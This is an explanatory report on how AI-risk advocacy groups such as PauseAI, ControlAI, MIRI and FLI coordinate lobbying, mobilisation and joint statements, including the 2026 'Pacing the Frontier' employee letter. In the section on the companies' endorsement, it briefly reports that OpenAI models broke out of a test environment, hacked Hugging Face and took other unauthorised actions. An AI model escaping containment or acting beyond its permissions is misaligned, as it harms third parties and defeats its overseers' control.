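# How AI-Risk Organisations Coordinate Their Advocacy

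## The organisations, their three kinds of work, and ways of acting together

AI-risk organisations are groups whose main aim is to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks and that they believe nobody would know how to control. A few started as research institutes and later turned to advocacy. Others, including ControlAI and PauseAI, started only in 2023.

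The organisations' work falls into three kinds. Direct lobbying means asking legislators and officials for a specific law, vote or public position. Public mobilisation means getting citizens to act, for example by marching, signing petitions or writing to their representatives. Persuasion means changing what people believe about AI risk, through books, media and briefings, without asking them to take a particular action. The groups sometimes do this work together but often do it separately, and how much they can work together depends first on what each wants governments to do.

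### What the groups ask for

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 as a volunteer network, and it now has groups in more than 15 countries. PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. A model would count as more powerful if it had over a trillion parameters, took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. All UN member states would sign a treaty and set up an agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs and deployments. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. PauseAI concedes that the safety problem may be unsolvable, in which case the pause would be permanent.

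The PauseAI name covers more than one organisation. The British branch belongs to the international federation, but PauseAI US is separate. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, the federation's chief executive, describe it as a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). Its leader is Holly Elmore, a former animal-welfare activist. In *Pause World*, Elmore also asks for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development, so the split does not come from this demand.

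Several groups ask for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, campaigns in Britain and the United States for laws that prohibit developing superintelligence. From 2000 to about 2022, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mainly on technical research into making such systems safe, then gave priority to warning people about them. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft international agreement of over fifty pages as an example of how states could prohibit superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses that draft. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a pause in its open letter of March 2023, but by late 2025 it was gathering signatures for a prohibition. Activists founded Stop AI in 2024. It grew out of a hashtag, "No AGI", according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. AGI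 is AI that matches human abilities in all areas. Unlike the other groups, Stop AI uses civil disobedience.

The remaining three make less drastic or different demands. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) produced the 2023 statement on AI risk that OpenAI's Sam Altman backed. Its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, promotes policies that keep the United States ahead in AI and protect it from AI-related threats to national security. Encode, an organisation of high-school and college students, works through ordinary legislation. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California safety bill for the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and has campaigned for laws against deepfakes, according to Ben and Severin, two volunteers who surveyed the field in 2025. Humans First, a newer American group with organisers from the left and the right, asks politicians to refuse money from the major AI companies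 and their investors.

These demands would affect an AI company differently. A pause would stop it from training models above a certain threshold until some condition is met. A ban on superintelligence would forbid one kind of system and could leave all less capable systems unaffected. Transparency rules, the main approach in American state legislation, would let the company keep building but require it to publish information such as its safety plans. A legislator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still vote for transparency. Someone who wants a ban may see the same vote as a first step, or as a way to appear active while the danger grows, so two groups with the same fear can disagree about tactics.

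### What lobbying, mobilisation and persuasion need from one another

ControlAI's "Direct Institutional Plan" is the clearest example of direct lobbying. Its staff design policies against superintelligence, then try to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, from lawmakers to civil servants and journalists, and ask each one to take a public position. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment, identifies one-on-one briefings of British parliamentarians as the most visible part of the plan. These briefings count as lobbying because ControlAI ends them by asking the politician to take a public position.

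A Humans First meeting in New York in March 2026 shows mobilisation at its smallest scale. In an auditorium at St. Michael's Church in Manhattan, organisers explained the campaign against AI-company donations. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* put the audience at close to 75, while Spitfire News counted more than fifty. Humans First chose the church because it was in a congressional district where AI companies were spending millions to defeat Alex Bores, a candidate who wanted to regulate them. Extinction was a low priority for some of those who came, and neighbours wondered whether data centres would raise electricity prices.

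The obvious example of persuasion is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, and MIRI (2025) reported that millions of people had viewed interviews and appearances by Yudkowsky and Soares. That figure comes from a fundraising post and measures attention rather than changed minds.

Da Rui and Fournes give the fullest account of why each kind of work depends on the others. They imagine an expert from ControlAI giving a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing. She more or less believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry her government is courting, and none of her voters has ever written to her about it. If constituents had been writing for six months, the same briefing would give her something she could defend to colleagues. Something similar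 happened at a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, where the parliamentarian Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support.

Mass letter-writing also depends on briefers. Da Rui and Fournes answer the objection that most letters will be clumsy by saying that briefers carry the argument, while the letters show that voters care enough to remember the issue at an election. On that view, a movement without briefers would put pressure on politicians without giving them a policy to adopt. Both kinds of work need persuasion, since citizens will not write about a danger they have never heard of. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

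Da Rui and Fournes describe this division of labour using a scheme from Bill Moyer, a social-movement strategist who argued in 2001 that a lasting movement needs four roles. Citizens treat the concern as normal and legitimate, change agents organise them, reformers work inside institutions, and rebels force the issue onto the agenda from outside. PauseAI casts itself as the change agent and puts ControlAI and MIRI among the reformers. Da Rui and Fournes admit that the scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb. They also ask for donations in the post, so they have reason to present organising as what the movement lacks. They mention a counterexample themselves, which is that states agreed to an international moratorium on human cloning without any strong body of voters demanding it. They reply that AI companies and governments have far stronger incentives to press on.

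One organisation can do more than one of these jobs. ControlAI says it has given over 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and has helped constituents send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. A group that both lobbies and mobilises needs partners less, but it has to pay for both kinds of work.

### From sharing information to a merged campaign

Acting together comes in degrees, and each step up costs a group more of its independence.

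- Groups can share information privately, for instance about which offices they have visited or which bill is about to move. Nobody outside need know, and no group has to change its plans.
- Endorsement means publicly attaching a name to a text, bill, campaign, candidate or organisation that someone else has produced. The endorser gives up a little control over its reputation and very little time.
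- With shared wording, groups settle on a sentence or a demand that all of them then use. Each has to let go of the phrasing it would have preferred.
- Joint events, such as the London march of 2026, require groups to agree on a date, a route and speakers, and to accept that reporters will treat everyone present as allies.
- In a merged campaign there is one plan, one budget and one set of spokespeople.

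Real cases do not always fit a single step. Staff from ControlAI, MIRI and FLI all testified in a series of hearings on AI at the Canadian Parliament. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti credits ControlAI's work for the hearings. The committee heard several organisations warn about the same danger, but each witness could use their own words and make their own recommendation. At the far end of the scale, the closest case to a merged campaign is one that PauseAI ran across 12 national groups, which had already accepted a common charter.

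Political scientists disagree about where on such a scale a coalition begins. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, 2025) reviews 80 articles and finds three definitions in use. Twelve of the articles count any groups on the same side of an issue as a coalition, 59 require some coordinated activity, and six require a formal organisation that binds the partners. ControlAI and MIRI both want superintelligence prohibited, so they belong to one coalition under the loosest definition, but to meet the strictest they would first have to set up a joint body.

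### What makes a campaign broad

Advocates often recommend a broad campaign, or broad tent, which is a coalition whose members have different concerns about AI but support a common demand. The usual alternative is focused messaging, in which a group always centres its message on extinction or loss of control. People debating the two approaches can easily misunderstand each other, because "broad" can refer to the members, the topics or the demands.

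FLI's 2025 petition had a wide range of signatories but made only one demand, the prohibition of superintelligence. The National (2026) lists among the signatories the entrepreneur Richard Branson, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

FLI's advertising campaign of February 2026, "Protect What's Human", covered a wider range of topics. It ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million according to Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026). Its leading voice was Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026) mentions safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare. Most of these are concrete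 harms, meaning ones people can already see or expect soon. A message with many topics can still lead to a single demand. Humans in Control, a grassroots group founded by Vael Gates in January 2026 and separate from Humans First, talks about AI replacing people and who pays for the damage it does, but its ultimate goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that humans cannot control.

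Each added demand gives some potential member a reason to stay out. The declaration that FLI's head of communications promoted in 2026 lists policy priorities ranging from keeping humans in charge to holding AI companies accountable, and its backers include Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. Da Rui and Fournes, by contrast, argue that a movement cannot rally behind a "carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". PauseAI has not always been so strict. Its 2024 proposal also recommended criminal liability for developers and a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, as other ways to slow progress.

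Research on diverse coalitions covers only one of these meanings. *When Diversity Works*, a study of 50 policy issues in five European countries, found that coalitions uniting different kinds of interests succeeded more often on issues with high public attention, while uniform coalitions did better on obscure ones. A varied membership signals wide support to politicians but makes cooperation harder. The finding gives some support for recruiting both Bannon and Sanders while AI is in the headlines, but it is not evidence for adding electricity prices to a leaflet about extinction.

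### What keeps groups apart

One advocate who tried to bring the American groups together described the effort in a discussion under the fifth post of *An Activist View of AI Governance*. The series is by a lobbyist at the Center for AI Policy, a US group that sought meetings with congressional staff, and the post was about "orphaned" policies, good ideas that no organisation had taken up. A commenter from the French centre CeSIA complained that the movement was badly coordinated and that everyone pushed their own idea. The advocate replied that coordination among the US groups had helped somewhat and then reached a limit. The groups had different funders, principles and interests, and telling one another about their projects, the lowest step of coordination, did not lead them to drop those projects for a common one. This is one person's experience, but much of the groups' recent history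 fits it.

Money divides these organisations. ControlAI's explanation of its plan devotes over 500 words to criticising Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, the main funder in AI safety. Transformer, which reported this, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. A loan from the wrong organisation can also do more harm than good to a group that wants Republican members, such as Humans First, which CAIS incubated and gave a starting loan. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, who presented the group as a Trojan horse for effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the field's funding. The post drew over 21 million views. CAIS denied the charge and added that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. Joe Allen, the conservative whom Schachtel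 thought CAIS had recruited for show, said that nobody told him what to say.

Groups that share almost everything else can be divided by principles. According to PauseAI, Stop AI exists because PauseAI's leaders would not let Stop AI's founders carry out illegal protests. Da Rui and Fournes also rule out alliances with anyone they expect to foster violence, and they distance themselves from general hostility to AI, partly because they fear the public will see PauseAI's members as Luddites. When Transformer published its guide, readers from PauseAI objected to the label "anti-AI", and the editors amended the article to clarify that not all the groups opposed every form of AI.

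The organisations also address different audiences. The CAIS Action Fund speaks to lawmakers and security experts about maintaining American leadership. MIRI holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with present methods. An official could agree with both, since a country can lead in AI without building superintelligence. But the two organisations would have to choose which message to put first in a joint leaflet, and either choice would weaken one of them with the people it most needs.

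Tax law adds a stricter limit in the United States. A charity under section 501(c)(3) can offer donors a tax deduction, but it may lobby only within limits and may not back or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation has more room to lobby and can do some election work, but its donors generally get no deduction. Some organisations therefore keep one of each, as CAIS does with its Action Fund. ControlAI's *About Us* lists its American entity as a 501(c)(4) and its British one as a private company limited by guarantee. A charity can join a 501(c)(4) in a campaign to inform the public, but it has to leave if the partner starts telling people whom to vote for.

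### When interest groups join alliances

Lobbyists for other causes faced the same choice long before AI was an issue. The political scientist Marie Hojnacki studied it in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (1997). She started from the idea that a group weighs whether an alliance would improve its chances of success against its need for a distinct identity, without which members and politicians have little reason to listen to it. She analysed American interest groups' actual decisions to join coalitions or stay out, using a probit model, a statistical method that estimates how each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. She also interviewed the groups' representatives. The factors she tested came from the context of the issue, what a group knew about its potential allies and, less directly, features of the group itself.

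The costs of joining an alliance were likely to outweigh the benefits when a group had a narrow interest in the issue or when potential allies signalled that they had little to contribute. Joining looked worthwhile when the alliance included an organisation that others saw as pivotal to success, when the group represented an expressive interest (a belief or value, rather than its members' material advantage), or when the group perceived strong organised opposition.

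These results give AI-risk organisations reasons both for and against joining alliances. The groups represent a belief about the future of humanity and face some of the richest companies in the world, so they ought to seek allies. But a group that cares only about extinction has a narrow interest in most AI bills, and may gain little from joining an alliance behind, say, a law on chatbots and children. None of the eight groups is plainly pivotal (one the others could not win without), although a particular legislator or a large trade union might be.

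Later research broadly agrees about what drives groups together. Pritoni and colleagues collected 77 hypotheses about joining coalitions from 16 of the articles in their review, and the original studies had confirmed 57 of them. The studies confirmed six of the seven hypotheses about attention and conflict around an issue, and all three about the presence of a third party that brings allies together. The idea that weak groups join more readily held in 11 of 12 tests, but the opposite idea, that strong groups do, held in five of seven. Pritoni and colleagues suggest that a group may need a minimum of resources to be able to join a coalition, however much it wants to. These tallies show how often researchers found the effect they expected, but not how large it was.

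Joining a coalition also doesn't guarantee that a group will contribute to it. Hojnacki's follow-up on five policy issues, *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances* (1998), found that coalition members were less likely to leave the work to others when they coordinated their activities and dealt with one another often. That is easier in a small coalition, and *Interest Group Coalitions in the States*, which draws on a survey of over 2,000 lobbyists in all 50 American states, found that coalitions tend to have ten members or fewer. It is much less clear whether coalitions win more often. Some of the studies that Pritoni and colleagues cite found that groups in coalitions had more influence on policy, and others found that they had less, depending on the make-up of the coalition, the issue and the arena in which the researchers measured success.

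## Short joint statements, from the 2023 letters to the 2026 employee letter

A joint statement requires only endorsement, so it is one of the easiest ways for people who disagree about much else to act together in public. Four such texts stand out in the debate about AI risk. FLI called for a pause in March 2023, and CAIS published a single sentence about extinction that May. FLI then called for a prohibition of superintelligence in October 2025. "Pacing the Frontier" came from employees of the leading AI companies in July 2026.

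All four statements involved the same trade-off. Mild or vague wording attracts signers who would refuse something stronger, but it commits them to less, so many people may sign a very small request.

### What each text asked for

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is the longest of the statements, at roughly 600 words. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. It also called for shared safety protocols under outside audit and seven governance measures, including a dedicated regulator, watermarks for AI-generated content and liability for harm. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported over 1,100 signers at launch, including Elon Musk and the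 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. FLI's count had reached 31,810 by August 2026. The laboratories did not pause, and six months after the letter FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, because their executives were in a "race to the bottom".

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to DailyAI (2023), 350 people signed at launch, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the kind of company that FLI had asked to stop two months earlier. CAIS wanted to open up discussion and to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the most severe risks seriously, meaning that people would know this and know that others knew it too. A researcher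 who had worried about extinction in private could see from the list that it was now respectable to say so. The statement does not ask anyone to do anything in particular, so the companies whose heads had signed it could go on building larger models without contradicting it, and they did so.

FLI's 30-word Statement on Superintelligence demands much more. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, 22 October 2025, and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. By August 2026 there were 134,015. The demand directly opposed White House policy. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted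 that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and that David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" only a week before. (FLI funds Transformer's publisher.) Bills to ban superintelligence followed in 2026, though not necessarily because of the statement.

"Pacing the Frontier" is about 160 words long. Its signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode,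 supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026). A copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on launch day, 28 July, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of all the signers on that list, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The letter had 1,324 signers when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it in early August.

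### How much a signature commits the signer to

The signature totals are hard to compare because the statements had different rules about who could sign. Anyone could sign FLI's two petitions, while CAIS gathered experts and public figures, and the 2026 letter was for employees of AI companies. The two FLI petitions are the easiest to compare. The 2025 petition is a twentieth of the length of the pause letter and its demand is far more drastic, yet it has over four times as many signatures. So a strong demand does not necessarily deter the general public from signing, at least when the statement is short. People were also much more familiar with AI by 2025, which probably accounts for part of the growth.

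A long text gives people more to disagree with, but many sign it anyway. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers of the pause letter in the spring of that year, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and a third had not read the whole letter. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it describe, but they agreed that AI development was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that signers weigh up such a document and decide whether they agree with it on average.

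*Why They're Worried* is coursework without peer review, and people who answer such an email may differ from people who ignore it. But the paper shows that readers may learn little about what the signers want, even from a demand as precise as a six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute itself warned in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signers' views.

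CAIS dealt with this problem by trimming its statement to a single 22-word sentence, to make it as widely acceptable as possible, according to techyes' *Ai risk warning 22 word statement*. Nobody can agree with one sentence "on average", so a signature on the CAIS statement is better evidence of what the signer believes than one on the pause letter. But it is much worse evidence of what the signer would support, because a person who wanted an immediate pause could sign it alongside a chief executive who planned to train a larger model that summer.

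The 2026 letter is longer than the CAIS statement, and its drafters relied on vagueness instead of brevity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admired the result and explained their method in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked for preparation to slow down later, which people could support without thinking the time had come. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown", and they did not spell out the threat to human survival. This let people with opposite hopes sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who also signed promised to fight to make sure "we don't pause forever". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's, as Mowshowitz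 reported in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

The Statement on Superintelligence is the hard case, because it makes a blunt demand and still drew signers from left and right. This is partly because the 30-word text gives no reason for the demand, so people could sign it for their own reasons. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), does give reasons, ranging from economic displacement and lost freedoms to national security risks and possible extinction. The signers' comments in the release differ widely. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt took the word to mean AI that grooms children and makes fortunes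 from advertising, whereas FLI defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The petition was therefore partly a conflationary alliance, in which members share a word but understand it differently.

The two conditions also softened the demand. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) nevertheless called it a ban, and the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium. A signer can read the text as a delay or as a permanent ban, depending on whether they expect scientists to solve the safety problem in five years or never.

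Most signers of FLI's 2025 statement, including Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, do not build AI and would lose nothing if it became law. When FLI listed AI executives who had signed, it named Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, but nobody who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, though some researchers at those companies did sign. The heads of all three had been willing to call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority in 2023, when signing committed them to nothing. The trade-off between broad support and strong commitments therefore still held in 2025, but it depended on who would be restricted. FLI could make a strong demand and keep a politically broad list because the demand would restrict only a small group outside it. To get the companies' leaders to sign as well, FLI would have had to weaken the wording until it hardly restricted them.

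### What a name tells a legislator

Legislators can't check most claims about advanced AI themselves, so they look at who is making them. How much a signature should sway them depends on how likely that person was to sign anyway. To use invented numbers, a MIRI researcher who made up their mind years ago might sign a warning about superintelligence with a probability of 95% if the danger were real and 90% if it were not. Their signature barely changes the odds that the danger is real. If a company's chief scientist would sign with a probability of 30% in the first case and 3% in the second, their signature makes the odds ten times higher. An unexpected signer gives legislators stronger evidence, as long as the danger is the most likely reason for signing.

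Steve Bannon's and Susan Rice's signatures show Republican and Democratic politicians that someone prominent on their own side has already backed the superintelligence petition, so taking the same position may be less dangerous than it looks. They are poor evidence that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, since neither signatory is an authority on machine learning. FLI drew attention to the pairing in its newsletter, asking who would have predicted that those two would sign the same letter. It released the petition together with a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but his figure seems to come from the 5% who supported the present lack of regulation, which is a different question from whether they wanted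 a race.

Both the number of employees who signed the 2026 letter and who they were matter. Andrew Trask compared the names with the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduced his count. By the evening of the first day, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Some 96% of employees had not, as a sceptical official could point out, but many of them may not have heard of the letter within a day. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

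Two readers who commented under Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether such letters influence politicians. One, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found them very useful, because officials know that they don't know what matters and a credible public signal helps them justify acting. The other compared the letter to petitions against nuclear weapons by physicists who had built the technology but had little say in what governments did with it. This reader thought employees' letters work when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return.

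### The objection from AI-ethics researchers

Many researchers who study the harms AI already causes criticised both 2023 texts. They argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already hurting, and that it helped AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful.

FLI's own pause letter illustrated the first complaint. The letter's first evidence that AI poses "profound risks" is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, cited in the same footnote as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The paper is about the environmental impact and built-in biases of large language models. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, drawing on the Guardian, reported that researchers FLI had cited harshly criticised the letter. Like FLI, these critics wanted the industry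 to change dramatically.

The second complaint grew louder after the CAIS statement, because company heads had signed that one. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. If an executive gains from a warning, because it impresses investors or encourages rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, the usual rule about unexpected signers doesn't apply, and the signature is not much evidence of danger. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave a simpler reason for releasing the statement, telling the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

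The pause letter's text is a fairly good answer to the concern about attention. FLI asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the public with propaganda and take away fulfilling jobs, and the letter's list of measures covers liability and threats to democracy. The signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried about misinformation, lost jobs, environmental damage and the concentration of power, and most did not foresee an apocalypse. In October 2023 FLI and Encode (then Encode Justice) published a joint letter supporting three US policies meant to address both present harms and future threats.

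The CAIS sentence is more open to criticism because extinction is the only AI risk it mentions. Its preamble, more than twice as long as the statement according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), does refer to a broad range of "important and urgent risks" and describes the severe ones as harder to talk about, but a reader who sees only the sentence misses this.

After signing the 2026 letter, the Google engineer Robert O'Callahan replied to the charge of self-interest in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). He believed that all the other signers he knew were sincere. He suspected that people look for hidden motives partly out of fear, because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said. He is probably right about his colleagues, but a company can profit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe, so their sincerity only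 partly answers the charge.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) treats the quarrel over the pause letter mainly as a sign of an emerging identity-based conflict between two groups. Once people belong to a present-harms camp or a future-risks camp, they may refuse to sign a text because of who wrote it, even if they agree with every word. Researchers have since run experiments on whether messages about extinction crowd out concern for present harms.

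### MIRI's case for a single demand

In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, MIRI rejects the idea of adding the ethics researchers' concerns to the demand. Some people had urged it to take a strong stand against AI art or robotic weapons, so that it could campaign on the simpler message of opposing AI. MIRI answers that it wants to ban superintelligence, considers this extremely urgent, and needs the largest possible coalition, including people with every sort of view on AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools.

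According to MIRI, such a coalition could break up in two ways. Its members might refuse to work with anyone who disagrees with them about, say, drones. Or its leaders might require everyone to agree on a list of other issues before they can cooperate on superintelligence, the one concern they share. An illustrator who wants AI art banned and a designer who uses it every day could both sign a call to ban superintelligence, but one of them would have to leave if the text also dealt with art. MIRI encourages people to work on the other issues separately.

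The page supports this with the example of the Cold War. Each side saw the other as a terrible threat, but both treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of danger, so they could set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on non-proliferation while remaining enemies. MIRI thinks an agreement on superintelligence needs so many countries, and so many factions within them, that it will fail if only people who agree on everything can take part.

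MIRI argues for a coalition with a broad membership, a narrow topic and a strong demand. The 2025 petition fits that description quite well, and its mixed list of signers is the best evidence that the approach can work. FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 instead covers many topics. MIRI's argument is weakest on motivation. Adding a demand drives some people away but gives others a reason to join, and few members of the public put extinction at the top of their worries about AI. In the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments had both seen what nuclear weapons do. An alliance against superintelligence has to persuade its members to prioritise something that nobody has seen yet, and a signature, which takes a minute, doesn't show that they would.

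### When the companies endorse the letter

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

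People in AI-risk and watchdog groups mostly welcomed the employee letter. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signers he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause with outside support, not a pause itself, and elsewhere he compared the letter to a call for help. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, raised his estimate of the chance that humanity will choose wisely, largely because of the letter.

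Nate Soares of MIRI was harsher. He called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024", then criticised it clause by clause in a commentary that Mowshowitz reprinted. The letter opens by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed", which he found an odd way to describe a technology that experts give anywhere from a 2% to a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He thought the phrase "to realize AI's potential" assumed that AI is a good thing that needs a little care. He expected the public to take "address emerging risks" to mean recent security failures, while some signers meant machines that replace humanity. Soares doubted that security measures or oversight would help much once AI systems were improving themselves. He would have written that society may need the "option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He was still glad that the letter existed,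 and he especially valued its plain statement that companies may soon automate AI research.

Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better but thought many fewer people would have signed if the letter had used the word "stop". He also defended the letter's ambiguity about risks as deliberate and correct. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed, shared some of Soares's unease. Thomas put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40% and thought the letter was close to the strongest text that so many people would accept.

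The companies' endorsement made the letter much stronger as testimony but removed most of its force as pressure on the companies. A senator can't easily dismiss the idea as science fiction when the chief scientists of rival companies and one chief executive warn that progress may escape their control. Their support also makes signing less risky for junior employees. But managers have little to fear from a petition that they helped to write, and this one asks the government to develop tools while leaving the signers' employers free to carry on. Company backing also revives the suspicion, raised earlier about the CAIS statement, that such warnings are advertising, although asking for the means to slow the whole industry down would be an odd way to advertise.

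Other people have already used the letter to ask for more than its signers did. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to demand that they pause AI development. He told them that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button", a loose paraphrase of the letter's request for tools for pacing. Groups that want a halt value a mild letter with prominent signers mainly because they can quote its warning and add a stronger demand themselves. Such use may also make cautious employees slower to sign the next letter.

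There is little evidence that the letter changed what the companies do. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter, while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. Altman had already said in July that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training, so the incidents may well be the main reason for these steps. Fortune added that both companies were reportedly working on new, more powerful models at the same time.

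## ControlAI's campaign to win over legislators one by one

ControlAI approaches politicians one at a time and asks them to sign a warning themselves. The statements of 2023 to 2026 reached politicians indirectly, through the signatures of scientists, celebrities and AI company staff. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had signed ControlAI's warning. About three people were working on the campaign, without a coalition.

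### From a cold email to a name on a website

García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, describes the campaign in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The group started with no contacts in Parliament. She first looked for politicians already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. If they didn't reply, she wrote again, because busy politicians tend to answer whatever is at the top of their inbox. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her for following up. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask whether a colleague might also be interested.

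A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so the office rarely has anyone with time to read about AI.

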